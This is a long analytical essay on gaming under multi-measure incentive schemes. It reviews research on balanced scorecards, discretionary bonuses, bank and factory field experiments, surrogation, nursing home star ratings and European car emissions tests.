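Fixing the weights in advance prevents this, but it may also make evaluators less willing to use information outside the scorecard. Journal of Accountancy's *Highlights of management accounting research* (2016) describes an experiment by Long, Mertins and Vansant (2015), who asked MBA students with corporate experience to evaluate the manager of a fictional shop. The measures were sales, profit margin, customer satisfaction and employee satisfaction. One group received a weight for each measure, and the other received none. Both groups also got information about things outside the manager's control, such as economic growth and competitors' actions, with no instructions on how to use it.

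The group with weights paid less attention to this outside information and so assessed the manager differently. This may be because the weights made the four measures look like a complete account of his performance, although participants had not been told to ignore the economy.

An evaluator who ignores a recession exposes a manager to risk he can't control. Holmstrom's repairman faced the same problem. Long and colleagues gave participants no evidence of gaming, so their experiment can't show whether fixed weights would also lead evaluators to overlook a manager who had bullied customers into high survey scores. That seems likely, because the bullying, like the recession, would be a fact outside the four figures.

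### A bonus worth paying

A supervisor's promise to reward what the formula misses has another weakness, which is that she can break it. The agent can go to court if the firm doesn't pay what the formula promises, but a court can't decide whether he deserved a discretionary bonus. Budde studies when such a promise is credible by supposing that the firm and the agent deal with each other year after year. If the firm refuses to pay a bonus *B* that the agent has earned, it saves *B* once, and he never trusts its promises again. It then loses the extra surplus that the bonus produced each year. The firm will pay only if

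*B* ≤ (yearly gain from the bonus) / *r*,

where *r* is the rate at which it discounts the future. At *r* = 0.1, £1.10 next year is worth £1 today. At *r* = 1, it takes £2.

In his example of selling and after-sales care, the formula can't include the measure of care. The firm wants one unit of each, but the agent does more selling and less care, so the firm gets a surplus of 9/10 instead of the first-best 1. A discretionary bonus can recover the missing tenth in two ways.

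| | Bonus alone | Bonus on top of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus needed | 1 | 1/10 |
| Yearly gain from keeping the promise | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Highest discount rate at which the firm pays | 0.1 | 1 |

If the bonus replaces the formula, it has to cover the whole cost of the agent's effort, which is 1. If the firm keeps the formula, a bonus of 1/10 is enough. The formula pays the agent 9/5 whether he chooses the mix it encourages or the one the firm wants, because both produce 3 points on the measure. His effort costs him 9/10 for the first mix and 1 for the second, so the bonus has to cover just the difference. Only a very impatient firm would break a promise to pay so small a bonus.

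When *r* is 2, even that bonus isn't credible, and Budde shows that the firm should ask for less. It promises a bonus of 4/90 if the agent closes two-thirds of the gap between the two mixes. He does 16/15 units of selling and 13/15 of care, and the firm still gets most of the available improvement.

A good formula can also weaken a firm's incentive to pay a bonus meant to replace the formula. The better the formula, the less the firm loses when trust breaks down and it has to rely on the formula alone. If the formula gave the firm only half of the first-best surplus, keeping trust would gain it 1/2 a year instead of 1/10, and it would pay the full bonus of 1 at discount rates up to 0.5. Budde avoids this problem by using the bonus only for what the formula misses.

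In this model, the firm's only temptation is to keep the bonus money. A supervisor at a bank pays bonuses out of the bank's money, so she may be more tempted to give them to the wrong people. Budde cites research in which a bonus pool makes the firm's promise to pay credible, since a firm that has fixed the total in advance saves nothing by withholding one person's share. But a pool doesn't stop a supervisor from favouring a friend, which leaves less for everyone else. Budde also assumes that the firm learns exactly how the agent's effort affected each measure, but the supervisors at Global Financial Services may have known much less.

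### When discretion moves the gaming

Supervisors' discretion can reduce gaming when it adds information that the measures miss. For example, a supervisor might cut a salesman's bonus because she saw him pressure customers, which the survey score doesn't capture. But if she sets the survey's weight at 60% this year because her favourite did well on it, she adds no information, since the score already included that result. Employees then game the choice of weights instead of the measures, and those with the most influence over the supervisor gain the most.

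A firm can keep much of the benefit by fixing the weights before the year begins and allowing a small bonus or deduction afterwards for facts outside the scorecard, an approach based on Budde's combination of formula and bonus. The experiment by Long and colleagues suggests the firm should also explicitly ask supervisors to look for such facts, because fixed weights may discourage them from looking.

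Making supervisors answer for their ratings is a less certain remedy. In the experiment by Libby and colleagues, people who had to justify their evaluations used more of the scorecard. But Dai and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Barlett, Johnson and Reckers in which superiors made worse use of relevant and irrelevant information when they were held accountable for evaluation results. They also cite Bol, Kramer and Maas (2016), who found that more accurate information reduced the compression of ratings only when the evaluation results were public.

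Who picks the measures matters as well as who weights them. According to Martin, a 2003 *Harvard Business Review* article by Ittner and Larcker warned that when a firm hasn't tested whether its non-financial measures lead to better results, self-serving managers can choose and manipulate measures to raise their own bonuses. A supervisor whose bonus depends on the sales of the branches below her also gains when one of them inflates its sales, so she may prefer not to ask how it reached its target.

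## Did firms that moved from one measure to many get better behaviour?

Few researchers have compared part of a firm that moved from one measure to many with a similar part that kept the old scheme. Those who have recorded mainly sales and profit, while laboratory researchers recorded people's judgments. Hardly anyone has measured gaming itself, which is hard to see in accounts because a branch that talks its customers into a good survey score looks much like one that earned it. Two field experiments, one in a bank and one in Chinese factories, did detect gaming, but neither involved a balanced scorecard.

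### The plumbing distributor's 17 measures

The study of the heating and plumbing distributor comes closest to a proper test. From August 2002 to July 2004, one of the distributor's British divisions used the scorecard bonus while another kept the bonus on branch profit. Griffith and Neely paired 156 branches of the first division with the nearest branch of the second, 4.5 kilometres away on average. Builders tend to buy from both divisions, so a local slump should hurt both branches of a pair. Griffith and Neely tracked the gap between paired branches from August 1999 to July 2005, adjusting for the weather and national demand. The new bonus cost about as much as the old one, just under £2 million, so the study compares two forms of incentive pay rather than incentive pay with none.

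Sales rose by an average of £4,538 a month more in the scorecard branches than in their pairs, about 3% of a typical branch's sales. This estimate compares the two scorecard years with the years before and after. Sales did not clearly fall back when the firm suspended the scheme, so a comparison with the earlier years alone gives a larger effect. The table shows this second comparison, in pounds per branch per month ("n.s." means not statistically significant).

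| | First year of scorecard | Second year | Year after it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +8,305 | +8,903 | +6,916 (n.s.) |
| Gross profit (sales less cost of goods) | +1,512 | +2,565 | +1,835 (n.s.) |
| Transport costs | +704 | +1,014 | +1,154 |
| Labour costs | +192 (n.s.) | +675 | +933 |
| Trading profit | +771 (n.s.) | +995 (n.s.) | −1,018 (n.s.) |

Griffith and Neely conclude that costs rose by at least as much as sales, leaving no gain in profit. However, their estimates of the change in trading profit are positive, at £771 and £995 a month, or 5% and 6.5% of the £15,300 average. The margin of error is wide enough to include a loss of about £600 or a gain of more than £2,000. Higher costs probably used up much of the extra gross profit, but we can't tell from the study whether any was left.

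These figures come from the 2008 working paper. The published version, *Performance Pay and Managerial Experience in Multitask Teams* (Griffith and Neely, 2009), reaches the same general conclusion, that the scorecard had some effect and that it varied between branches.

Nobody counted gaming, but the pattern allows some inferences about it. Taking sales from sister branches can't explain the rise in sales, because the gains and losses would cancel in the division's average. Shifting sales by a few weeks can't explain a rise over two years. Discounting might explain part of it, since branch staff could negotiate prices. In the first year, the extra sales earned a gross margin of about 18%, against 30% for the division's sales overall. By the second year, the margin on the extra sales was 29%, so if staff did use discounts to raise sales at first, they seem to have stopped.

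Transport is a better candidate, because its cost rose by 17% and then 24% of its average level, while sales rose by 5–6%. The scorecard measured transport costs directly, but only as one of four yes-or-no tests in its "operational efficiency" measure, alongside stock, debtors and labour. A branch that ran more vans to win sales therefore risked little of its bonus on that test, although the higher cost would also have reduced its profit measures.

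### Did the new measures cover the old blind spots?

The firm added a measure called inter-company co-operation to discourage the competition between branches that the profit bonus had rewarded. A branch scored higher when more of its customers also traded with other branches. In terms of Budde's model, the measure covers a direction of effort that the profit bonus missed.

The weights were less helpful. Taking a sale from a neighbouring branch could still raise a branch's sales growth, profit growth and return on capital, and each of these earned as many points as co-operation, the only measure that discouraged the practice. The net effect on the branch's score would depend on how near it was to each cut-off.

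The scorecard may not have corrected the old bonus's incentive to delay investment. One of its financial measures was return on capital employed, which divides profit by a total that includes fixed assets. A manager who puts off buying a forklift truck keeps that total down. If the purchase would also have reduced this year's profit, postponing it helps his profit growth and his profit as a share of sales too. All three measures then favour delay, so adding the second and third does nothing to correct the first. None of Griffith and Neely's results covers investment, so they don't show whether managers acted on this incentive.

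Some of the data were poor as well. Only 32% of staff answered the employee satisfaction survey of December 2002, and the firm used the result anyway. One of the 20 branch managers the researchers interviewed by telephone said some figures were simply wrong. Another complained that he could do nothing about cash collection if a customer had no money. A third said of the reds, ambers and greens in his monthly report, "I knew which ones I could influence easily". He worked on those and left the rest.

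Every green is worth the same, so he has no reason to prefer a hard measure that matters a great deal to the firm over an easy one that matters little. This is gaming by neglect, but he neglects measures on the scorecard instead of work outside it. Jensen feared something close to this from a scorecard without stated trade-offs. Chasing easy points would be harmless if they were also the valuable ones, but the firm had not set the points that way.

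### Which branches gained

Results varied widely between branches. Over the two years, branches earned between 16% and 74% of the non-financial points available to them, with a median of 52%. Sales rose by more than £14,000 a month in the half that scored above the median. In the other half, they rose by £2,000 to £3,500 a month, which was not statistically significant.

The working paper's profit figures for the high-scoring half appear to be a mistake. They can't be averaged with the low-scoring half's figures to give the overall result, and they closely resemble the estimates for labour costs. The low-scoring half lost £838 and £979 a month in trading profit in the two years (neither loss was statistically significant). If the halves are equal in size, the high-scoring half must have gained roughly £2,400 and £3,000 a month to produce the overall average. Gains of that size would still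 support the claim that branches with good non-financial scores did well financially.

The correlation between the share of non-financial points a branch earned and its profit relative to sales was 0.66. This would be encouraging if the points led to the profit, because points that branches had merely gamed wouldn't be expected to go with it. But a good manager may do well on everything. Griffith and Neely separated branches that had been financially strong before August 2002 from those that had been weak, and found the same pattern in both groups. This helps control for differences that were already visible before the scheme, but not for a branch getting a better manager in 2003. Some of the non-financial measures, including operational efficiency, also had costs or sales in their formulas, so part of the correlation probably comes from the formulas themselves.

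The estimated gains were also larger in branches whose managers had more than ten years' experience. The scorecard raised monthly profit there by £1,854 in the first year and £2,218 in the second. Judging by the size of the estimates, this must be trading profit. In the other branches the gains were £206 and £70, which are indistinguishable from zero. The statistical evidence that the two groups differ is fairly weak in the second year and weaker in the first.

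The interviews suggest why experience might matter. The scorecard showed a manager that he had kept 5% fewer customers than a year earlier, but not which customers had gone. One experienced manager relied on counter staff who had been with him for years and would mention that a regular hadn't been in for a week, so that someone could act on it. A less experienced manager had no way to act on the same number. Griffith and Neely conclude that the information in the scorecard mattered more than the incentive, but the firm introduced both at once, so their design can't separate the two. Experience could also matter because of the incentive, by helping managers decide which of the 17 measures to work on.

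### A second wholesaler

Neely (2008), in *Does the Balanced Scorecard Work*, used the same method at a British electrical wholesaler where the old bonus had led to elaborate gaming. The firm paid branch managers on their branches' profit and credited each sale to the branch that delivered it, so branches undercut each other for the same order. When an electrician from Newcastle working in London rang his usual branch for 200 light bulbs, the Newcastle branch would send them 300 miles by special delivery rather than pass the order to a London branch.

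In January 2001 the firm switched to a traffic-light scorecard and stopped sending branches their profit and loss accounts. It also made the value of a point depend on the whole firm's profit, so that a branch shared a little in the harm it did to others. Neely compared 56 of the firm's branches with a competitor's branches in the same towns, and none of the 24 monthly tests showed a significant difference in growth of sales or gross profit. The competitor's parent company had bought the firm in 2000, but the competitor had kept its traditional reporting. The change had seemed to work because the firm's total sales were 3.3% higher in 2001 than in 2000 and fell sharply in 2002, after it brought back the profit reports, though gross profit was lower in 2001 than in 2000.

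This result is weaker evidence against the scorecard than it sounds. Neely set each branch's figures for January 2000 to 100, and the standard error of most comparisons was about 7 points, so a test would usually miss a difference smaller than about 14 points, such as the sales gain of around 5% at the plumbing distributor. The scheme also lasted only a year.

The only evidence on gaming is an anecdote from the human resources director, who said that one of the most competitive regional managers had begun passing orders to colleagues in other regions. The firm wanted exactly this change, but the director was not a neutral source, since the firm's board had offered to resign if the new owner blocked the scorecard. Neely had spent two years helping the firm design and introduce the scheme, which makes his mostly negative conclusion more credible.

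### Better figures for supervisors at a bank

*Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Manthei and Sliwka, 2018) studies a German retail bank that started with no systematic figures on what each employee had sold, so branch managers divided a bonus pool among their staff by judgment. In July 2003 the bank gave the managers of 23 branches a record of each employee's profit contribution, covering loans, investment products, building-society savings plans and credit cards. It chose the 23 at random within groups of similar branches, and more than 250 others carried on as before. Managers used the new figures to set individual targets and were told to allocate the bonus accordingly.

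Manthei and Sliwka's model explains why the figures should matter most for minor products. Without them, a supervisor has to find out how each employee is doing in limited time. The more time she spends on a product, the more her rating reflects the employee's actual results rather than what she already expected. In the model, an hour checking a profitable product improves her overall estimate more than an hour checking a minor one, so she checks the profitable product more closely.

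Suppose that one product is worth twice as much as another, that the variance of true results and the variance of an hour's observation are both 1, and that she has four hours per employee. In the model, she spends three hours on the main product and one on the minor one. Her rating then reflects three-quarters of any extra results on the main product and half of any on the minor one. For each pound of bonus rate, the employee earns 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 for more effort on the first and 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 for more on the second. Accurate figures raise these rewards to 2 and 1, which is a third more for the main product and double for the minor one. If she supervises twice as many people and has two hours for each, the rewards without figures fall to 1.25 and 0.25, so accurate figures help more in a large branch.

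The results fit this fairly well.

| Approximate change in profit | All branches | Six or fewer staff | More than six staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | +1% (n.s.) | −3% | +2% (n.s.) |
| Investment products | +18% | +28% | +15% |
| All products | +2% | 0% (n.s.) | +3% |

Loans brought in more than 90% of the bank's profit and earned about five times as much per transaction as an investment product, so managers had probably been watching them already. Profit from savings plans rose by around 42%, but that estimate is very imprecise. The rise was partly due to staff in the branches with the new figures, who rushed more than other staff to buy before a government subsidy was expected to end. The 10% rise for credit cards was only weakly significant.

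In the small branches, staff responded to the new measures by shifting effort between tasks, without adding to profit. Everyone there sold every product, so arranging investment appointments left less time for loans, whereas larger branches could let some people specialise. The small branches lost some of their most profitable business as a result. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem, and it arose even though the added measures were good ones.

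The bank's staff also gamed the start of the scheme. The chosen branches knew about it two months ahead. During that time their employees arranged about 11% more customer appointments than before, but profit did not rise until July, when the individual records began. In July, appointments from the previous month predicted profit better in these branches than in the others, and no such difference appeared in other months except for savings plans in February. Manthei and Sliwka infer that staff met customers in June and delayed the sales until they would count. The statistical evidence is modest (*p* = 0.046 for total profit and about 0.09 for loans, investment products and credit cards), but the bank's representative confirmed that staff could influence the date of a sale, especially for investments.

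Held-back sales lower profit before the change and raise it afterwards, which makes the scheme look more effective than it was. They can't account for the whole effect, because the gain was about as large in the last quarter of the year as in the third. The added figures covered profit on sales in all four product lines, but not whether the products suited the customers. Manthei and Sliwka acknowledge that staff might have sold investments whose risks made customers worse off. It is somewhat reassuring that the bank tracked cancellations and later extended the system to all its branches.

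The design is less like a scorecard than it looks, because the several records the bank added were all in euros of profit and added up to a total the bank already cared about. The bank therefore didn't have to invent weights for combining the measures, as the plumbing distributor did.

### Paying for quantity in Chinese factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) directly tested what happens to a task that nobody measures. They worked with five manufacturers of clocks, alarms and GPS devices in Fujian, China, and chose simple jobs such as packing. The factories recorded how much each worker produced but checked at most 5% of the goods for quality, and could not trace a faulty item to the person who had made it. The researchers secretly hired inspectors to check every item and record who had made it, so the workers still believed that nobody was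 tracking the quality of their work.

The experiment involved 126 workers over nine sessions, which usually lasted three days each. After a baseline period, half received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and the others received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped. In one session the bonus averaged about 40% of base pay.

Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. The 72.4% is a relative increase, so a worker who had made one mistake per hundred opportunities would now make about 1.7. Most earlier field experiments had found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues think this is because workers in many of them knew that someone could see the quality of their work, even when their pay didn't depend on it.

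Two studies suggest that a record of the second task can protect it without a bonus attached, as long as somebody might act on the record. Hossain and List had offered a quantity bonus in one of the same factories, on tasks whose quality management could observe, and found no trade-off between quantity and quality. Chetty, Saez and Sándor paid academic referees to meet a deadline, which made them faster without affecting the quality of their advice to the journal's editor, who knew who they were. Their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter. Neither study is a controlled comparison of visible and invisible quality on the same task.

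Nearly all of the response came from workers on an hourly wage, whose output rose by 29.0% and defect rate by 97.0%. Workers already paid by the piece increased their output by only 3.7%, and their defects did not change significantly. In the published version, which has the same title, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also report a significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat rate.

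In the researchers' own model, a worker on a piece rate has already shifted effort from quality to quantity before any bonus is introduced, so the bonus has less effort left to divert. The results therefore don't show that piece-rate pay protects quality. The factories had also chosen their own pay systems, so the two groups could have differed in other ways, although all the jobs were simple and needed little training.

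The experiment confirms the multitask prediction but doesn't test whether adding measures helps. Hong and colleagues never offered a bonus for quality as well as quantity, so we don't know whether a second measure would have brought defects down again or led workers to skimp on something else.

### The wider literature

Other studies of scorecards compare whole organisations. Neely cites Davis and Albright (2004), who matched nine pairs of bank branches and found better financial results in those with the scorecard. He also cites a survey by Ittner and Larcker (2003), in which only 23% of organisations consistently built and tested the cause-and-effect models that Kaplan and Norton recommended. Those that did had a return on assets 2.95% higher and a return on equity 5.14% higher. Well-run companies are more likely to do this work, so we can't credit the models with the difference. Much of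 the other evidence Neely reviews consists of surveys, some by consultancies, and Kaplan and Norton's own published case histories.

*Consequences of Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2020) is a meta-analysis of research on the family of systems that includes the balanced scorecard. It starts from the observation that researchers had proposed and tested several benefits of these systems, with results that were not "unequivocally clear".

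Pooling studies reduces chance error but not errors that the studies share. If the same managers report both how fully they use a scorecard and how well their company is doing, enthusiastic managers will tend to rate both highly. Pooling a hundred such surveys would give a precise estimate that was still biased by their enthusiasm. The problem is worse for gaming, because a manager whose measures had all improved through gaming would truthfully report that measured performance had risen.

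### Mistaking the measure for the goal

All the explanations so far assume that people know the difference between the measure and the goal and choose to serve the measure. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, studied *surrogation*, in which managers lose sight of that difference. A manager told to build customer loyalty and given a satisfaction score to track it may come to think of raising the score as the job itself, even if he is neither cynical nor greedy.

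Choi and colleagues base their predictions on attribute substitution, a psychological theory that people who face a hard question tend to answer an easier one instead without noticing. For example, a manager may answer "What is our score?" instead of "Are our customers loyal?" Paying the manager on the score should strengthen this tendency, while paying on several measures of the same goal should weaken it, perhaps because the manager then has to think about what the measures have in common, and because they will sometimes conflict. In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found support for both predictions.

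These experiments are the most direct evidence in favour of adding measures. They concern a benefit that Budde's model can't represent, because its agent always knows exactly what each activity is worth. But the evidence is narrow, because the experiments compared one measure of a goal with several measures of the same goal. A balanced scorecard usually spreads its measures over many goals, with one or two for each. The plumbing distributor's supplier group, for example, contained only spending with approved suppliers, which a manager could easily take to be the whole of good supplier relations. With 17 measures, he can have a dozen separate chances to mistake a measure for the goal itself.

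Taking away the bonus would probably not be enough to prevent it, if Ridgway was right about how people read purely informational measures.

Surrogation also reached a wide audience through a 2019 *Harvard Business Review* article by Michael Harris and Bill Tayler, who was one of the three researchers behind the 2012 experiments. They used the case of Wells Fargo, the American bank whose staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank wanted lasting relationships with its customers and tracked them by cross-selling, the number of its products that each customer held. Surrogation plausibly explains why executives kept pressing for a higher number as though it were the relationship. It is a weaker explanation for the behaviour of the employees who opened the accounts, since they presumably knew that inventing a customer's consent did not improve the relationship.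 They were deliberately gaming the measure, under pressure from people who may have been surrogating.

More measures might have helped the executives, depending on which ones they picked. An unwanted account raises the number of products per customer, the number of new accounts and the share of customers with more than one product, so a report with all three would have shown progress on every line. The share of new accounts that customers went on to use would have been a better check, because an unwanted account that goes unused lowers it.

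## Does it matter who produces the added measure?

Measuring the share of new accounts that customers go on to use also helps a bank because an employee can open an unwanted account by himself, but he can't raise the share unless the customer uses the account. A firm can rarely estimate how much cheating changes a measure, but it can usually find out who produces the figure. It could therefore prefer added measures from a source that the people it judges do not control. Regulators judged American nursing homes and European car makers on some figures that those organizations controlled and some that they did not, so both cases offer a test of this rule.

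### How a nursing home gets its stars

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older and poorer Americans, has given nursing homes one to five stars since December 2008. CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) sets out three parts, each with its own stars:

- **Health inspections:** state inspectors arrive unannounced about once a year and stay several days. They record faults, which earn points according to how serious and widespread they are, from 4 for an isolated fault that could cause some harm to 150 or more for a widespread, immediate danger. Fewer points are better.
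- **Staffing:** six measures cover nurses' hours per resident and staff turnover. The data come from payroll records that homes submit every quarter.
- **Quality measures:** there are 15. Ten, including falls and pressure ulcers, come from assessments of residents by the home's own staff. The other five, including hospital admissions, come from *claims*, the bills that providers send to Medicare.

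The overall rating starts from the inspection stars. A home gains a star for a five-star staffing rating and loses one for a one-star staffing rating, and the same rule then applies to its quality rating. A home with three inspection stars can therefore finish with five overall. CMS lets a home with one inspection star gain only one more, because it doesn't want the other ratings to outweigh what trained inspectors saw.

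Under the 2023 rules, about 59% of the possible points in the quality part came from the homes' own assessments and the other 41% from claims. A home with full marks on everything it assessed itself could have ranked in the second-worst tenth of the country on all five claims measures and still earned five stars for quality. CMS has raised the thresholds since then. According to *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User's Guide for July 2026 Refresh*, a notice from the industry association AHCA/NCAL, the latest increase was half the average improvement in scores. If some of that improvement came from inflated reporting, an honest home whose scores stayed the same moved closer to losing a star.

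### Were the stars inflated?

Between 2009 and 2013, nursing homes reported their own staffing and quality figures. *Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018) studied 1,219 Californian homes over those years. The researchers had reason to expect inflated figures, because higher ratings went with higher profits. Their earlier paper, *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (2016), put the average profit per resident per day at $10.44 for a three-star home and $16.88 for a five-star home. They also cite research finding that one-star homes lost market share after the ratings appeared and five-star homes gained it.

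The share of homes with four or five stars for quality rose from about 40% in 2009 to 60% in 2013, and the share with four or five stars overall rose from 35% to 55%. The distribution of inspection stars did not change.

This doesn't prove that the homes were inflating their own figures, because inspection stars could hardly have risen. CMS awards them on a curve within each state. The best 10% of homes get five stars, the worst 20% get one, and the rest are split equally between two, three and four. If every home in California had halved its faults, the state's distribution of stars would have stayed the same. The curve also makes stars hard to compare across states. Under the cut-offs in CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2026), a home with 40 inspection points in August 2026 got two stars in Alabama and four in California.

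Comparing the same homes' results on both kinds of measure gives better evidence, since a curve leaves the homes' order unchanged. Han and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.2 between inspection stars and self-reported stars in the same year. Good self-reported ratings in one year also did not predict better inspections in the next, though they should have if the homes had really improved. But a low correlation is ambiguous, because inspections cover kitchens, medicines and residents' rights, among other things, and a measure of something different may correlate weakly with them even if everyone is honest.

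Han and colleagues therefore turned to a third source, complaints that residents and others made to the state. According to NIHCM (2017), a foundation that funded the research, homes with the same inspection stars had similar numbers of complaints even when their overall stars differed, while homes with the same overall stars had quite different numbers. The self-reported parts of the overall rating thus seem to have added little information about how often people complained. The comparison favours the inspections somewhat, because the inspection rating already included some of the same complaints.

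Their evidence on motive is weaker. They measured a home's incentive by the extra profit it could expect from reaching its highest possible rating, and found that homes with a larger incentive gained more stars from self-reporting. But a home with five inspection stars has no incentive by this definition and cannot gain stars, so the definition itself produces part of the association.

The estimate of how many homes were cheating started from homes that showed no sign of inflation. A model fitted to those homes predicted the highest rating each of the others could plausibly reach, and any home above its prediction counted as a likely inflator. The published estimate is 6% to 8.5%, and larger and for-profit homes were more likely to be among them. This can't be a full count, because the method would miss homes that exaggerated but stayed below their predicted maximum, as well as any inflation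 common to the homes used to fit the model.

### Checking the homes against hospital bills

A nursing home resident who breaks a hip in a fall usually goes to hospital, and the hospital bills Medicare. The home should also record the fall in its own assessment. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), who audits CMS, compared the two records. According to the *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025) from the Long Term Care Community Coalition, an advocacy group, the unreported 43% amounted to nearly 18,400 of 42,000 falls between July 2022 and June 2023, and the share missing ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC.

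The omissions made the published figures misleading in some comparisons. HHS OIG found that the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported the falls it examined, so a family that chose a home for its low rate may have chosen one that underreported falls.

The pattern doesn't prove intent, because a home that fails to record falls will show a low rate whether its staff are careless or dishonest. For-profit and chain homes omitted falls most often, which is more suggestive of intent because they may have more to gain from a good rating, though large organisations may also keep worse records. Falls also go unreported outside nursing homes. HHS OIG (2026) cites its 2023 finding that 55% of serious falls among patients receiving care at home were missing from the providers' assessments.

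Residents of nursing homes with lower star ratings fell more often, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*, a law firm's summary of the audit and a companion report. So a rating that combines inspections with self-reports can carry some information even when one of its components is misleading.

The inspector general used the hospital bills as a check and recommended that CMS make the homes' fall data complete and accurate. CMS agreed, but both of the audit's recommendations remain open, with an update due in January 2027. CMS already uses claims in the rating itself for another measure, the use of antipsychotic drugs. These drugs can be dangerous for residents, and homes sometimes use them to sedate people with dementia. According to CMS, the measure is the percentage of long-stay residents who receive the drugs,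 excluding anyone with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome. A home could improve its figure by giving fewer residents the drugs, leaving prescriptions off its assessments, or recording that more residents had schizophrenia.

CMS began to audit schizophrenia records in January 2023 and cuts a home's quality rating to one star for six months if it finds inaccurate coding. In January 2026 it also added claims to the measure. CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) calculated that this would raise the national rate from 14.64% to 16.98%. If the total number of residents measured is taken as unchanged, the old measure missed about one in seven of the residents now counted. Misreporting explains only part of the difference, because the old measure looked at a seven-day window and so also missed drugs that residents took at other times, even in homes that reported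 honestly.

The new source also had errors. The first version counted some residents with schizophrenia who should have been left out. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User's Guide* reports that a correction in April 2026 had little effect on ratings.

### Payroll instead of a form

For staffing, CMS changed the source of the data instead of adding a check. Nursing homes used to report their staffing around the time of an inspection. They now submit each staff member's paid hours for each day. Homes still send the figures themselves, but a false entry has to match their wage records, which an auditor can ask to see. A home that fails or ignores an audit gets one star for staffing for three months.

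Daily data also made new measures possible. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019), in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*, found from the payroll records that staffing fell at weekends and rose around inspections. A report made at inspection time would have overstated a home's usual staffing. In July 2022 CMS added weekend staffing and turnover to the rating. CMS counts a worker as having left if the records show no hours for 60 consecutive days, so a home can't lower its turnover by failing to report a resignation.

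Payroll data still contain errors. HHS OIG's *CMS's Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* (2026) checked registered nurses' hours for March 2024 and estimated that about 938,000 of them, or 5%, lacked the support that federal rules require. These hours affected about 42% of the nurses. According to LeadingAge, an association of care providers, homes reported hours that nobody had worked but also left out hours that nurses had worked and been paid for. Some counted meal breaks or training. These errors are more like bad bookkeeping than an effort to raise star ratings, though they added hours on balance.

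This 5% can't be compared directly with the 43% for falls, because one counts hours and the other injuries, and the audits covered different periods. The two percentages also don't show how much switching to payroll data improved staffing figures. Measuring that would require auditing the old forms against the same standard. The payroll case does show that the home can keep supplying a figure if it is hard to falsify and someone can check it.

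### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

European car makers had even more control over their official figures. Until 2017, a car's official fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions came from the New European Driving Cycle, a laboratory test of about 20 minutes on rollers, with gentle acceleration and a short burst at motorway speed. The maker prepared the car and chose and paid the company that tested it. The rules did not prevent tricks such as pumping up the tyres. Makers had strong reasons to want low figures, because from 2012 the European Union phased in a limit on the average official emissions of each maker's new cars, and several countries taxed cars by their official emissions.

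Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared official fuel ratings with fuel purchases by Dutch drivers and found that the gap widened sharply as regulation tightened. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, combined driving data from several countries and estimated that new cars in 2001 used about 8% more fuel on the road than in the test, and new cars in 2017 about 39% more.

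Litres per kilometre are not graded on a curve, so this is better evidence of a drifting measure than the nursing homes' stars. Drivers may also have changed, for instance by using air conditioning more, but that could hardly explain a gap nearly five times as large. Gaming is cheaper than making a car more efficient, and in Reynaert and Sallee's simulations carmakers passed on enough of the saving through lower prices that buyers came out ahead, even those who had believed the ratings, while the harm from the extra emissions fell on everyone else.

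The Union replaced the test with a longer and faster one, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure, for new models from September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. The new test has stricter rules for preparing the car, but it is still a laboratory test that the maker arranges. German drivers' records suggest that the gap fell to about 8% for cars new in 2018, but the same research group found that it had grown again to about 14% by 2022.

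Part of that rise may come from makers first gaming the figures in the opposite direction. The Union planned to use results from the first years of the new test to convert its later limits, so makers briefly had a reason to declare high emissions and get looser limits afterwards. In 2018 the European Commission reported signs that some were doing so. Once the baseline was set, the incentive reversed, and declared figures could fall without any change in the cars.

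Since 2021 every new car has had to carry a device that records the fuel it uses, and the Commission uses these records to measure the gap itself. Its first report, in March 2024, found that petrol cars new in 2021 emitted about 24% more carbon dioxide on the road than their official figure, and diesel cars about 18% more. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figure, which assumed that people drove them on electricity far more than they did. The Union has since lowered the assumed share of electric driving. These estimates are higher than the German ones for similar years, probably in part because the drivers differ, so it is clearer that the new test narrowed the gap for petrol and diesel cars than by how much.

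The recorders produce an independent figure, but manufacturers still have to meet their limits on the laboratory figure. A larger gap between the two figures embarrasses manufacturers, but they aren't fined for it.

### Nitrogen oxides

The Union went further for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Diesel cars are the main problem. New models from 2014 had a limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, which they met in the laboratory. The same research group tested 15 modern diesel cars on the road that year and found average emissions about seven times the limit. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that millions of its diesel cars carried software that recognised the laboratory test and cleaned the exhaust fully only during the test.

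A second laboratory test that ran the car in the same recognisable way could not have caught that software. The Union added a test on public roads. An engineer fits a portable analyser to the exhaust and drives the car in ordinary traffic for about an hour and a half, in town, on country roads and on a motorway. The test became binding for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. The Union later reduced this to about 1.5 times, and then lower still.

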